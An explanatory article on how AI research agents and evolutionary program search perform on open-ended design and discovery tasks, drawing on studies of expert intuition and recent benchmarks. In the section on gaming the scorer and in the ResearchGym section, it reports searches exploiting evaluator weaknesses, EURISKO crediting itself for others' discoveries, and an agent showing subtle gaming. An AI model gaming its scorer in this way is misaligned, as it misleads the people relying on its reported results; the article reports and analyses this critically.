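# Where AI research agents fail on open-ended design and discovery tasks

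## Research agents, open-ended tasks and experienced judgement

A research agent is a language model that runs code and other tools in a loop to carry out a research or design task. On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that executes the commands the model writes, returns their output, stores files and notes between steps, and starts the next round. With a harness, a model can read papers, write a training script, run it on a graphics processor, examine the results and draft a paper about them, over hours or days and with little human help.

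Much of the interest in such agents concerns AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) observe that many forecasts of explosive AI progress involve AI systems soon doing AI research, and they call the evidence on whether agents can answer open-ended research questions thin. Engineering design and laboratory science raise the same question, since an agent may propose a part for people to build or an experiment for them to run.

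In research, a program can check whether code runs and whether an error rate fell, but somebody has to judge what is worth trying, what a surprising result means, when to abandon an approach and when the job is done. Experienced people do this partly by feel. Psychologists have studied this kind of intuition for decades, though more in chess players and fire officers than in scientists.

### The research loop

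Suppose an agent receives a small language model, a body of text and forty hours on one graphics processor, with the instruction to bring the model's training loss as low as possible. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The agent first reads what it may change, what the rules forbid and how much time it has. It then proposes a change, such as a larger learning rate (the size of the correction that the model makes after each batch of text). It edits the training script to make this change and runs it, and the script may crash twice before it finishes.

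The agent then has to interpret the result. The loss has fallen from 3.41 to 3.38, perhaps because of the larger learning rate. But the gap may be no bigger than the gap between two identical runs that start from different random numbers, in which case the agent has learned nothing yet. Depending on its interpretation, the agent might raise the rate further, repeat the run to see whether the gain holds, or leave learning rates alone and look at the data. It repeats this cycle until the budget runs out or it decides that it has done enough, and then it writes a report. The full record of the run, called its trajectory, consists of the messages, tool calls, code, data and report. A reader can search the trajectory for the step at which a project went wrong.

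The loop also includes backtracking to earlier choices. An agent backtracks locally when it redoes a botched run or undoes one change. Backtracking at project level means abandoning the whole approach and starting again from the question. This discards days of work, far more than local backtracking does, and no error message shows when it is needed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments, from research taste, defined as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In its benchmark, the model under test describes experiments in words and reads reports of what happened, while another agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. Because the benchmark supplies the problem, it covers only the experimental part of taste and doesn't test whether a model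 can pick interesting problems.

### Tasks with a fixed score and tasks without one

The loss in the example is a fixed score, meaning a measure set in advance that a program computes for any attempt. The task is still open-ended because there are a great many acceptable ways to lower the loss and no list of them.

A fixed score reduces how much an agent has to reason. The agent can compare any two attempts, keep the better one, change something and try again. If it repeats this for long enough, the score will often improve even when the agent cannot explain why. Kirgis and colleagues divide earlier evaluations of AI research roughly by whether they have a fixed score. Programs score some of them, such as Kaggle competitions (public data analysis contests) and races to train a small model faster. In others, an agent writes a whole paper and people review it.

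In a different sort of task, an agent has to find out whether a reliable detector for shifted data can exist. For example, a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in X-rays from its own scanners, then buys new scanners whose images look slightly different. The model may have become less accurate, but nobody will have confirmed diagnoses for months. A detector would use only the new images to warn the staff when accuracy has dropped.

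The loop has the same steps as before, but a round no longer ends with a number, so the agent has to decide what counts as progress. In the loss task, somebody else had decided that before the agent began. Here, a short argument shows that no detector works in every conceivable case. In principle, two hospitals could produce the same images while the right diagnoses differ, and a detector that works from images alone would have to give the same answer in both places. The agent has to judge whether this answers the question or only proves something that the whole field already knows and that has little bearing on the shifts real scanners cause. If it then builds five detectors and all of them fail on three small datasets, that might be evidence that the task is impossible, but the detectors might also have been poor or the datasets odd. The agent has to decide which shifts count, how reliable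 a detector needs to be, what would convince a sceptic, and whether a failure is a finding or a reason to start over.

When a task has no score, an agent can make one up, such as the share of known accuracy drops that a detector catches on ten public datasets. But catching those drops may not have much to do with what the researcher wanted to know. Kirgis and colleagues see this as the limit of hill-climbing, the practice of improving a number by small steps. In their view, an agent cannot use it to find a good set of hypotheses or to recognize that its approach has failed.

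### Heuristic search

Heuristic search means trying candidates one after another, guided by rules of thumb and a measure of progress, without covering every possibility. The idea is about as old as AI. Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes a problem as a test that picks out solutions and a generator that produces candidates. The candidates lie in a problem space, and move generators turn one candidate into another. Today the candidates are usually called states and the moves operators. Since a search mostly has to choose among candidates that do not yet pass the test, it also needs an evaluation function, which estimates how promising each one is. Newell and Simon warn that in chess such estimates are approximate and often wrong.

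A small design problem has all of these parts. A flat steel bracket sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kg) at its tip. It should be as light as possible, its width may not go below 10 mm, and the stress in the steel may not exceed 150 newtons per square millimetre. For a bar of width b and thickness h, with the thickness measured in the direction of the load, the greatest bending stress is

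6FL / (b h²),

where F is the load and L the length; here that comes to 120,000 / (b h²). Weight goes with the cross-section, b times h. A state is a pair of dimensions. The operators add or remove 1 mm of width or thickness. The evaluation function is the cross-section, and the search throws out any bracket over the stress limit.

Suppose a search for the lightest bracket starts at 20 mm wide and 8 mm thick, a cross-section of 160 mm², and always moves to the lightest permitted neighbour. It goes to 20 by 7, then narrows the bracket to 17 by 7, where the cross-section is 119 mm² and the stress is 144. It stops there because a millimetre less in either dimension exceeds the stress limit and a millimetre more adds weight. Yet a bracket 10 mm wide and 9 mm thick also stays within the limit, at a stress of 148, and its cross-section is only 90 mm², about a quarter less. To reach it, the search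 would have had to accept a heavier bracket for a while.

Anyone who had read the formula or made a few brackets would not search like this. The formula squares thickness but not width, so a thick, narrow bar beats a thin, wide one, and a designer who knows this can go almost straight to the answer. Newell and Simon argue more generally that a problem solver that knows enough goes directly to its goal and has to search where its knowledge runs out, so the amount of search does not measure intelligence. They cite evidence that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the time sometimes explored a million.

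An exhaustive search is rarely possible. If each state leads to B others, a search D moves deep has B^D branches. A bracket with ten dimensions and twenty possible values for each has about ten trillion versions, and simulating them all on one computer at a minute each would take about 19 million years.

Searching for longer also cannot overcome the limits of the search space, which is the set of designs a search can reach given how it represents and changes them. A folded bracket with an L-shaped section might be lighter still, but no sequence of 1 mm changes to a flat bar produces a fold. Newell and Simon give a purer example, in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Someone could try arrangements almost for ever without noticing that the missing squares are the same colour. Since every domino covers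 one square of each colour, no arrangement works. Newell and Simon admit that changing the representation may only move the search from solutions to ways of representing the problem, and they call the process of finding representations largely unexplored.

They also take up the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how you can recognise what you are looking for if you do not know what it is. They answer that you can have a way to test a solution without having a way to construct it. This is right for the bracket, but it does not resolve the puzzle for the detector question, which comes without a test.

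### Experienced judgement

People who face such questions in their work rely on experienced judgement, which is the ability to tell what is promising, suspicious or good enough before proof is available. They learn it from past cases. Research taste is the part of this judgement that researchers use to pick problems, design experiments and draw conclusions from them. The classic studies of experienced judgement come from other fields, starting with chess.

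Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With randomly placed pieces, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's better memory was therefore specific to chess. Later experiments found that stronger players keep an edge even on random boards, though a much smaller one.

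Chase and Simon also timed the gaps between pieces. Pauses of more than two seconds seemed to separate groups, and within a group the pieces tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. More than three quarters of the master's groups belonged to a few common types, such as chains of pawns or the shelter around a castled king. On this account, players learn patterns through years of practice, and good moves come to mind along with the patterns. This fits the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but consider better ones. Newell and Simon estimated that a master needs around 50,000 patterns, a figure that others have disputed. One master is weak evidence for a theory, and he recalled more groups than the theory predicted, as well as larger ones. But the main result replicated de Groot's, whose masters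 had shown the same kind of recall.

Fire officers have less information than chess players and usually less time. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents and identified 156 points where more than one course of action was open. The officers had compared options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type, which brought a course of action to mind. The researchers used these findings to build the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, the officer matches the scene to a prototype, which brings expectations about what will happen next and an ordered list of usual responses. The officer takes the first response, often imagines carrying it out, and then uses it, adjusts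 it or moves on to the next.

The expectations matter as much as the responses. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water did less than it should have, the house was getting intensely hot, and it was very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to the mismatch with the usual pattern. A researcher who distrusts a result that looks too good is probably doing something similar.

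Recognition can also fail. Another officer had to rescue a woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. In under a minute, he went through four ways of securing her, one after another, and settled on a ladder belt, which is made for firefighters in heavy coats. She slipped through it and fell, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler, but he thought of it only afterwards because rescuers no longer saw rope as a main tool. Officers also relied on recognition much less when a situation was new to everyone. At an oil pumping station that burned for a week, it accounted for 10 of 22 decisions, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere. The officers there deliberated in groups and eventually brought in consultants.

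The officers reconstructed their thoughts from memory, in some cases years later, and Klein and colleagues did not study whether the decisions were correct. The interviews are good evidence about how experienced people make decisions, but hardly any evidence about how good those decisions are.

### When experienced judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) asks when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who get things right, and Kahneman much of his studying confident people who get things wrong. Kahneman had himself been overconfident as a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army, where he felt sure of his verdicts even though statistics showed that they were close to worthless. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

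Kahneman and Klein adopt Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and argue that it needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns has both, and experienced nurses can notice an infection before blood tests come back positive. Experts who make long-term political forecasts have neither a regular environment nor prompt feedback, and in Philip Tetlock's study they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can't use their confidence to tell whether an intuition comes from skill, because it feels the same either way.

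Practice can even make matters worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Skill can also vary between tasks within the same job. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it the rule.

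Research meets these conditions in some places and falls far short of them in others. Someone who trains models every day sees hundreds of loss curves and finds out within hours whether a guess about one of them was right. That part of the job is fairly similar to the nurse's work on the ward. Jaffe and Sherburn built their tasks for quick feedback and easy checking, and they accept that this may overstate how far research taste has been automated.

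Choosing a whole research direction is harder to learn from experience. A project can take months or years, so a researcher may finish only a few dozen in a career, whereas a chess master spends something like 10,000 hours at the board. A sound idea can fail because of a bug, and a weak one can succeed on a lucky run. Researchers seldom learn how the directions they rejected would have turned out. A senior researcher who believes in a direction may also give it the best students and the most computing time, so its success is weak evidence that the direction was better. Peer review is a noisy measure of finished projects too, since reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

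Training in research methods does not fully prevent errors of intuitive judgement. Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for various experiments. The experts relied on intuition, chose badly and broke rules they certainly knew. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead.

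Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, comparing expert judgement with mechanical prediction. Formulas did better in 63 of the studies and experts in 8, with no difference in the rest. But a formula of this kind needs a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, and the detector question has neither.

Researchers may well have better judgement than this suggests. A survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein also draw on, lists physicists and mathematicians among those with genuine expertise and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without. But showing that researchers judge well requires measuring each kind of judgement separately, including how well they forecast the outcome of research. For tasks with a fixed score, evaluators usually use an expert baseline. Human specialists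 attempt the same task as the agent under stated conditions, such as the same computing budget and the same help with code, and the evaluators record their results. When a task has no fixed score, experts have to grade the work themselves, so any flaws in their judgement affect the grade.

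## Search against a fixed score

When a program can score every attempt, an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the best. In evolutionary program search, the attempts are themselves computer programs, and a language model writes new ones by editing earlier ones. Computer scientists have evolved programs through random edits for decades, but most random edits break the code, while a language model's edits usually run and often make sense. In 2023, Google DeepMind showed that a model could help discover new mathematics this way, evolving one function at a time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method to whole codebases, and most later systems follow its design.

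### How evolutionary program search works

A popular test problem is to pack 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square without overlaps to maximize the sum of their radii. To set up the search, a human programmer supplies task instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is the code that scores each candidate (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). For this problem, the evaluator checks that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap, then adds up their radii. The first program might place 25 equal circles in five rows of five and fit a tiny one into a gap, for a total of about 2.541. The best known packings reach about 2.636.

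The search then repeats a cycle. It picks a parent program, usually one with a good score, from the pool it has kept so far. The harness writes a prompt that contains the task, the parent and perhaps a few other programs from the pool with their scores. The model replies with an edit. In AlphaEvolve, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the edit consists of blocks that each contain a passage of the old code and its replacement. The harness applies the edit, then runs and scores the new program, which joins the pool if it does well enough. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) puts the usual number of cycles at hundreds to thousands.

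The program can be a small search that starts from a rough layout and adjusts the circles for a few minutes, rather than a list of where each circle goes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) counts this among AlphaEvolve's strengths, because the compute-intensive model only has to design a search strategy, which ordinary processors can then run with little compute.

The pool helps keep the search from getting stuck the way it did with the steel bracket, but not if all the programs in it descend from one early success. AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve therefore divide the pool into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that a line of programs with mediocre scores can survive long enough to become good.

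Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, does not use a pool. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) summarizes it, the agent changes the script that trains a small language model, runs it, and restores the previous version unless the score has improved. A version of the prompt in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) lets the agent change anything in the script, including the model's architecture and size. Every run lasts exactly five minutes, according to Garry's List. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, which stays comparable even if the agent changes the vocabulary.

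Karpathy's agent hill-climbs along a single lineage, and nothing in the loop forces it to return to an older version. But the same agent continues across experiments, so it can learn from a failure, whereas AlphaEvolve's model receives only what the harness puts into each prompt. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 improvements. About 97% of the attempts therefore produced no improvement, which matters little when an attempt takes five minutes. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is a useful check because changes that had helped the small model only by chance would probably not have helped the larger one.

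### Comparisons with people

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, rather than the 49 that Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. Google also uses programs that AlphaEvolve wrote, including a scheduling rule that the company says recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources worldwide.

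The baseline in these cases was the best published result. Some of those results had stood for decades and others had received little attention, so beating one shows that a result is new but not how well a person would have done with the same budget.

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a target loss with as little training as possible. On its optimizer track, competitors try to use as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model after each batch of text), the schedules, the initial values and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents work on this track for two weeks in May. One ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and the other ran Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Together they made about 10,000 runs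 and used about 14,000 hours on H200 graphics processors. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

That is a 2% lead, and the agents built on human work to reach it. Bakouch (2026) recounts in *the era of (auto) research* that human competitors had overtaken the agents shortly before the company published its results. The team restarted the agents, gave them the human records from the previous few weeks and told them to improve on those.

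Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers a later, more controlled test of 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s for up to eight days. According to Plushcap's summary of the same title, the agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best claimed human result was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists how much of that gap each model closed.

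| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |

The agents were ahead of people in May, but a few months later the best agent was behind, even though it had improved by about 200 steps. Opus 4.8 finished well short of the older Opus 4.7's May result, possibly because Opus 4.7 had recent human records to build on. According to Plushcap's summary, the leading models mostly found techniques already known in the field. The human results are not a strict expert baseline, because nobody limited or recorded the hours and computing time that the competitors used.

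Agents have also worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Kirgis and colleagues list one such system, an Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, among those with a fixed score. Several agents work on the training method in parallel, and the score is how well the strong model performs afterwards. Its developers reported that it did better than people in a limited comparison.

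Heuristic programming contests offer a fairer comparison, because everyone gets the same problem, scorer and deadline. Nobody can compute a perfect answer in the time allowed, so competitors write programs that find good ones. In July 2025, the Japanese contest site AtCoder held a ten-hour final for invited human competitors and let an OpenAI model take part. The model came second, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. That December, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular four-hour contests against several hundred people. The conditions are still not quite equal, since an agent can write and test far more programs in four hours than a person can.

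### How much of the success belongs to the search

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether the many parts of an evolutionary system are worth including. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana AI, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling has a model write many programs, each from scratch, and keeps the best. Sequential sampling has the model write programs in batches. The prompt for each new batch includes a random handful of the programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

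Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. On ten old AtCoder problems, each of the two simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so some of the close results could have gone the other way, but there is little sign that its extra complexity helped.

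How people framed the problem made a larger difference. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the lowest possible value of a constant in an inequality. AlphaEvolve and every method in the comparison lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and could optimize them more easily. With the same $20 budget, every method then reached 0.3482, a further drop roughly twenty times as large as the first.

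Prompts contain human knowledge too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints such as placing larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. The system found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them.

The kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, is an exception. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while none of the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its set-up, so the gap doesn't show that its selection rules made the difference, but an experiment at $20 per problem can't rule that out.

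Learning from the scores seems to help. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a minimal form of evolutionary search. It samples a batch of edits to the best program so far, replaces that program if one of the edits scores at least as well, and repeats. On three mathematical problems, they compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. It did better on two and about the same on the third. On the circle-packing problem, it set a record among published methods using an open model of modest size, after about 7,000 programs and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. The new record differs from the previous one in the eighth decimal place.

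*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer advantage for evolutionary search over prompting alone on an engineering problem, writing programs that control how a mobile network shares out its capacity. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 64 proposals per run, with ten runs for each method. All three evolutionary variants kept improving throughout their runs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. Together, these studies probably show that building on what has scored well helps, that elaborate rules for doing so add much less, and that the search space can matter more than either.

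The starting program can limit what an evolutionary search finds. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of evolutionary search in computer systems research, gives two examples. In a database problem, the search began with a program that never reordered the columns of a table, and it stagnated without discovering that it could choose a different order for each row. In a scheduling problem, a simple greedy program was a better start than a stronger published policy, because the stronger one narrowed what the search explored. In another case, the researchers had to notice that a search was stuck and guess what it was missing. It improved again after they put specific hints about the algorithm into its prompt, while a search that kept the generic prompt made no further progress.

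### AM and EURISKO

The argument over who deserves the credit predates language models. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics. It began with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 rules of thumb for changing them and rating the results. Each concept was defined by a short Lisp program. AM altered these definitions, collected examples and worked on whatever its rules rated most interesting. It arrived at counting numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. After that it found little of interest.

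In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that Lisp and elementary mathematics are so closely related that a small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. For example, a Lisp program that tests whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then moves on to the rest of each list. If a mutation deletes the comparison of elements, the remaining program tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. By choosing Lisp, Lenat had given AM a search space dense in good mathematics. As AM moved further from Lisp's building blocks, the definitions grew longer and small changes produced meaningful ideas less often.

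Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also altered its own rules of thumb. These changes rarely produced anything useful while each rule consisted of a few long pieces of Lisp. Lenat had to split every rule into many small parts before single changes made sense. EURISKO then helped him design the fleets with which he won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. He weeded out the program's bad ideas himself, and he credited about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

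Language models ease the difficulty Lenat and Brown identified, because they can make sensible changes to a long program. But as the inequality shows, somebody still has to choose what the program may represent. AM also had no fixed score for judging its success. Its rules for interestingness guided the search, and Lenat, who already knew what primes were, recognised which of its concepts were important.

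### Gaming the scorer and fitting noise

EURISKO was also an early example of gaming. It credited its rules for helping to discover valuable concepts. One rule it had created rose almost to the top of the ratings by finding concepts that were already valuable and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers.

Modern searches do something similar, because they keep whatever scores well, whether or not it is what people wanted. Suppose the evaluator for the circles accepts overlaps smaller than a millionth, to allow for rounding. A search could then enlarge every circle slightly into its neighbours and break the record with an invalid packing. When records differ only in the eighth decimal place, that tolerance is easily large enough to decide the outcome. Beck and colleagues saw their searches exploit weaknesses in the checking code and added tests of the values and data types that programs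 return. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system in which a second agent reads each candidate and rejects any that it recognises as exploiting the evaluator.

Noise can mislead a search even when the scorer is unbiased. Suppose an agent designs fifty harnesses for answering competition mathematics questions, all of which would get 40% right in the long run. It tests each on 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the expected best score is about 51%. The agent keeps the top-scoring harness and reports an eleven-point improvement, although that harness is no better than the others.

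Gideoni and colleagues found much the same thing in practice. Three automated methods, including ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, designed harnesses using questions from one year of an American mathematics competition. The harnesses' accuracy fell by more than ten points on the next year's questions. A much simpler design, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about five points and beat all the automated designs on the new questions. The new questions were probably harder, but not by enough to explain the automated designs' larger drop. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions led to a better choice. An experienced researcher might have insisted on this from the start, but it is also easy to write into the harness as a rule.

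A search can also fit the peculiarities of its test cases. Contest problems usually have public cases, which competitors can use while they work, and private cases, which decide the ranking. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) rescored programs from four evolutionary systems on AtCoder's private cases. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many, even though its public score had gone up.

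### Stalling after early gains

Pelleriti and colleagues also analyzed 121 evolutionary runs of 100 rounds each, covering 16 mathematical and contest problems and five models. In a typical run, the score jumped and then stayed flat, and most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On the contest problems, the typical run found its best program about halfway through.

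About 30% of the lines of code the models added exactly matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during the run in 118 of the 121 cases. Some repetition is harmless, since a search may have to restore a line after a failed experiment. But a person who kept deleting and restoring the same lines, more and more often, would probably conclude that the approach was exhausted, and the searches included no step for making that judgment.

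The models most often adjusted numbers in the code. Edits that changed the structure of the algorithm had about one and a half times the odds of improving the score, but they were much rarer. To test what the late rounds contributed, the researchers took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with a standard automatic method, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one case, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning reached 0.886. At least on these problems, much of what looked like continuing discovery was parameter tuning, which the search did not do especially well.

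### When attempts are expensive

All these searches could succeed even if most of their attempts failed. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a benchmark that keeps the fixed score but makes each attempt slow and laborious. It took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods that the paper had improved on. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the strongest of the older ones, and it could call the scorer at any time. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a different dataset or setting.

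GPT-5 worked on each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model fees per run. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average and beat the older method in one of the 15 runs. That run, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, also came out ahead of the paper's withheld method, but the lead is unclear because the task had two measures. The run scored far higher than the withheld method on one (0.589 against 0.463), but its 0.525 on the other was below even the older method's 0.573.

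On average, a run made about eight attempts at its main sub-task, compared with 700 in Karpathy's experiment. With so few attempts, an agent has to choose them well and not waste any, but GPT-5 often chose poorly and wasted attempts. Its methods had different names but tended to share one idea. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method in the more than 20 runs the researchers looked at combined the same two known techniques. The task description left the approach open and the prompt encouraged the agent to search the literature, but the agent usually settled on an idea early, often one close to the code it had received.

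Progress levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve, and much of the time went into retries. They also gave the agent a tool for running several experiments at once, which made things worse. In one run it started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. In another case it sent more than 50 messages to check on a stalled job without noticing that the log never changed.

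To test whether bad ideas or bad execution held the agent back, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the core idea of the withheld method. It still failed to beat the older methods, and they conclude that execution limited it more than ideas did. In one reinforcement learning task, the agent described the method correctly, but its data generator never produced any data. The hint did help on a task about splitting up text from materials science, where the agent reached 83% of the paper's score, compared with 49% in its best run without a hint. With only one hinted run per task, the experiment is weak evidence of how much each factor contributed to the failures.

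Two other agents, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex, had 24 hours and a $20 budget. Claude Code completed 43% of the sub-tasks and Codex completed 63%, but neither matched the withheld method on any of the five tasks. Claude Code also showed signs of subtle gaming.

Newer models have probably overcome some of these problems. In the speedrun, Fable 5 cut almost 300 more steps after its first day, long past the point where GPT-5 had levelled off in ResearchGym, and Kirgis and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 agents handled all the engineering in two research projects without help. But a speedrun agent starts from a working script and can keep trying when ideas fail, rather than having only eight attempts in a run. Its progress is therefore weaker evidence of whether newer models would pick better ideas when they can test only a few.

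## How far agents' designs depart from known ones

In the NanoGPT speedrun and on at least one ResearchGym task, agents mostly used known techniques. The scores in these tests cannot measure how common such borrowing is, because a borrowed method gets the same credit as an invented one. To find out how original agents' designs are, someone has to compare them with published work.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for machine-learning methods in *When AI Designs AI*, using six tasks: identifying bird species in photographs, labelling emotions in online comments, sorting scientific papers by subject, predicting links in a protein network, and forecasting two series of measurements, one from an electricity transformer and one of the weather. They collected 327 human reference entries for the tasks, with their papers and any available code. The number of entries per task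 ranged from 24 for labelling emotions to 81 for sorting scientific papers.

### Distance to the nearest human method

Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Yang and colleagues therefore divided each task into modules, which are the steps that lead from the data to a prediction. Language-model agents drafted the division from the human methods' code, and human experts sent it back for revision until they were satisfied. Every method then has a coordinate, which lists its choice in each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which their choices differ, and the distance of an agent's method a from the set H of human methods is the distance to the nearest one:

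d(a, H) = min over h in H of Σ_v [x_v(a) ≠ x_v(h)].

Here x_v(a) is method a's choice in module v, and the bracket is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose the bird task had five modules and people had published only two methods, P and Q.

| Module | P | Q | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | random crops | random crops | random crops |
| Main network | transformer | convolutional | transformer |
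| Fine detail | zoom in on beak and wings | none | zoom in on beak and wings |
| Training loss | standard | contrastive | contrastive |
| Final prediction | one network | average of several | average of several |

The agent's method differs from P in the loss and the final prediction, and from Q in the main network and the treatment of detail. Its distance is 2, although all of its choices come from P or Q. If someone had also published a version of P that averaged several networks, the same method would have a distance of 1. If the agent had instead invented a new loss, the distance would still be 2, because it would differ from P's loss just as the contrastive one does.

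The distance therefore cannot distinguish invention from borrowing. Yang and colleagues also counted how many individual choices were new. When a new choice fitted an existing module, they added it to that module's list. They classed a method as outside the design space only if the modules could not describe it, so a method inside the space can still contain new choices.

### What the agents built

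Three of the six agents used the Claude Code harness with one model each: Opus 4.8, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The others were Codex with GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI with Gemini Flash 3.5, and MLEvolve, a harness for machine-learning research, also with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted each task both with and without a prepared collection of the reference papers and code, which made 72 configurations. Each configuration was limited to 24 hours on one V100 (an older graphics processor) and ten scored solutions.

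Ten configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight on the emotion task and one each on birds and weather. The best agent identified 93.55% of the birds, compared with the human record of 93.10%, and the best weather forecast had an error about 5% below the record. No agent reached the human best on the other three tasks. The smallest error on the transformer series was 34.7% above the record.

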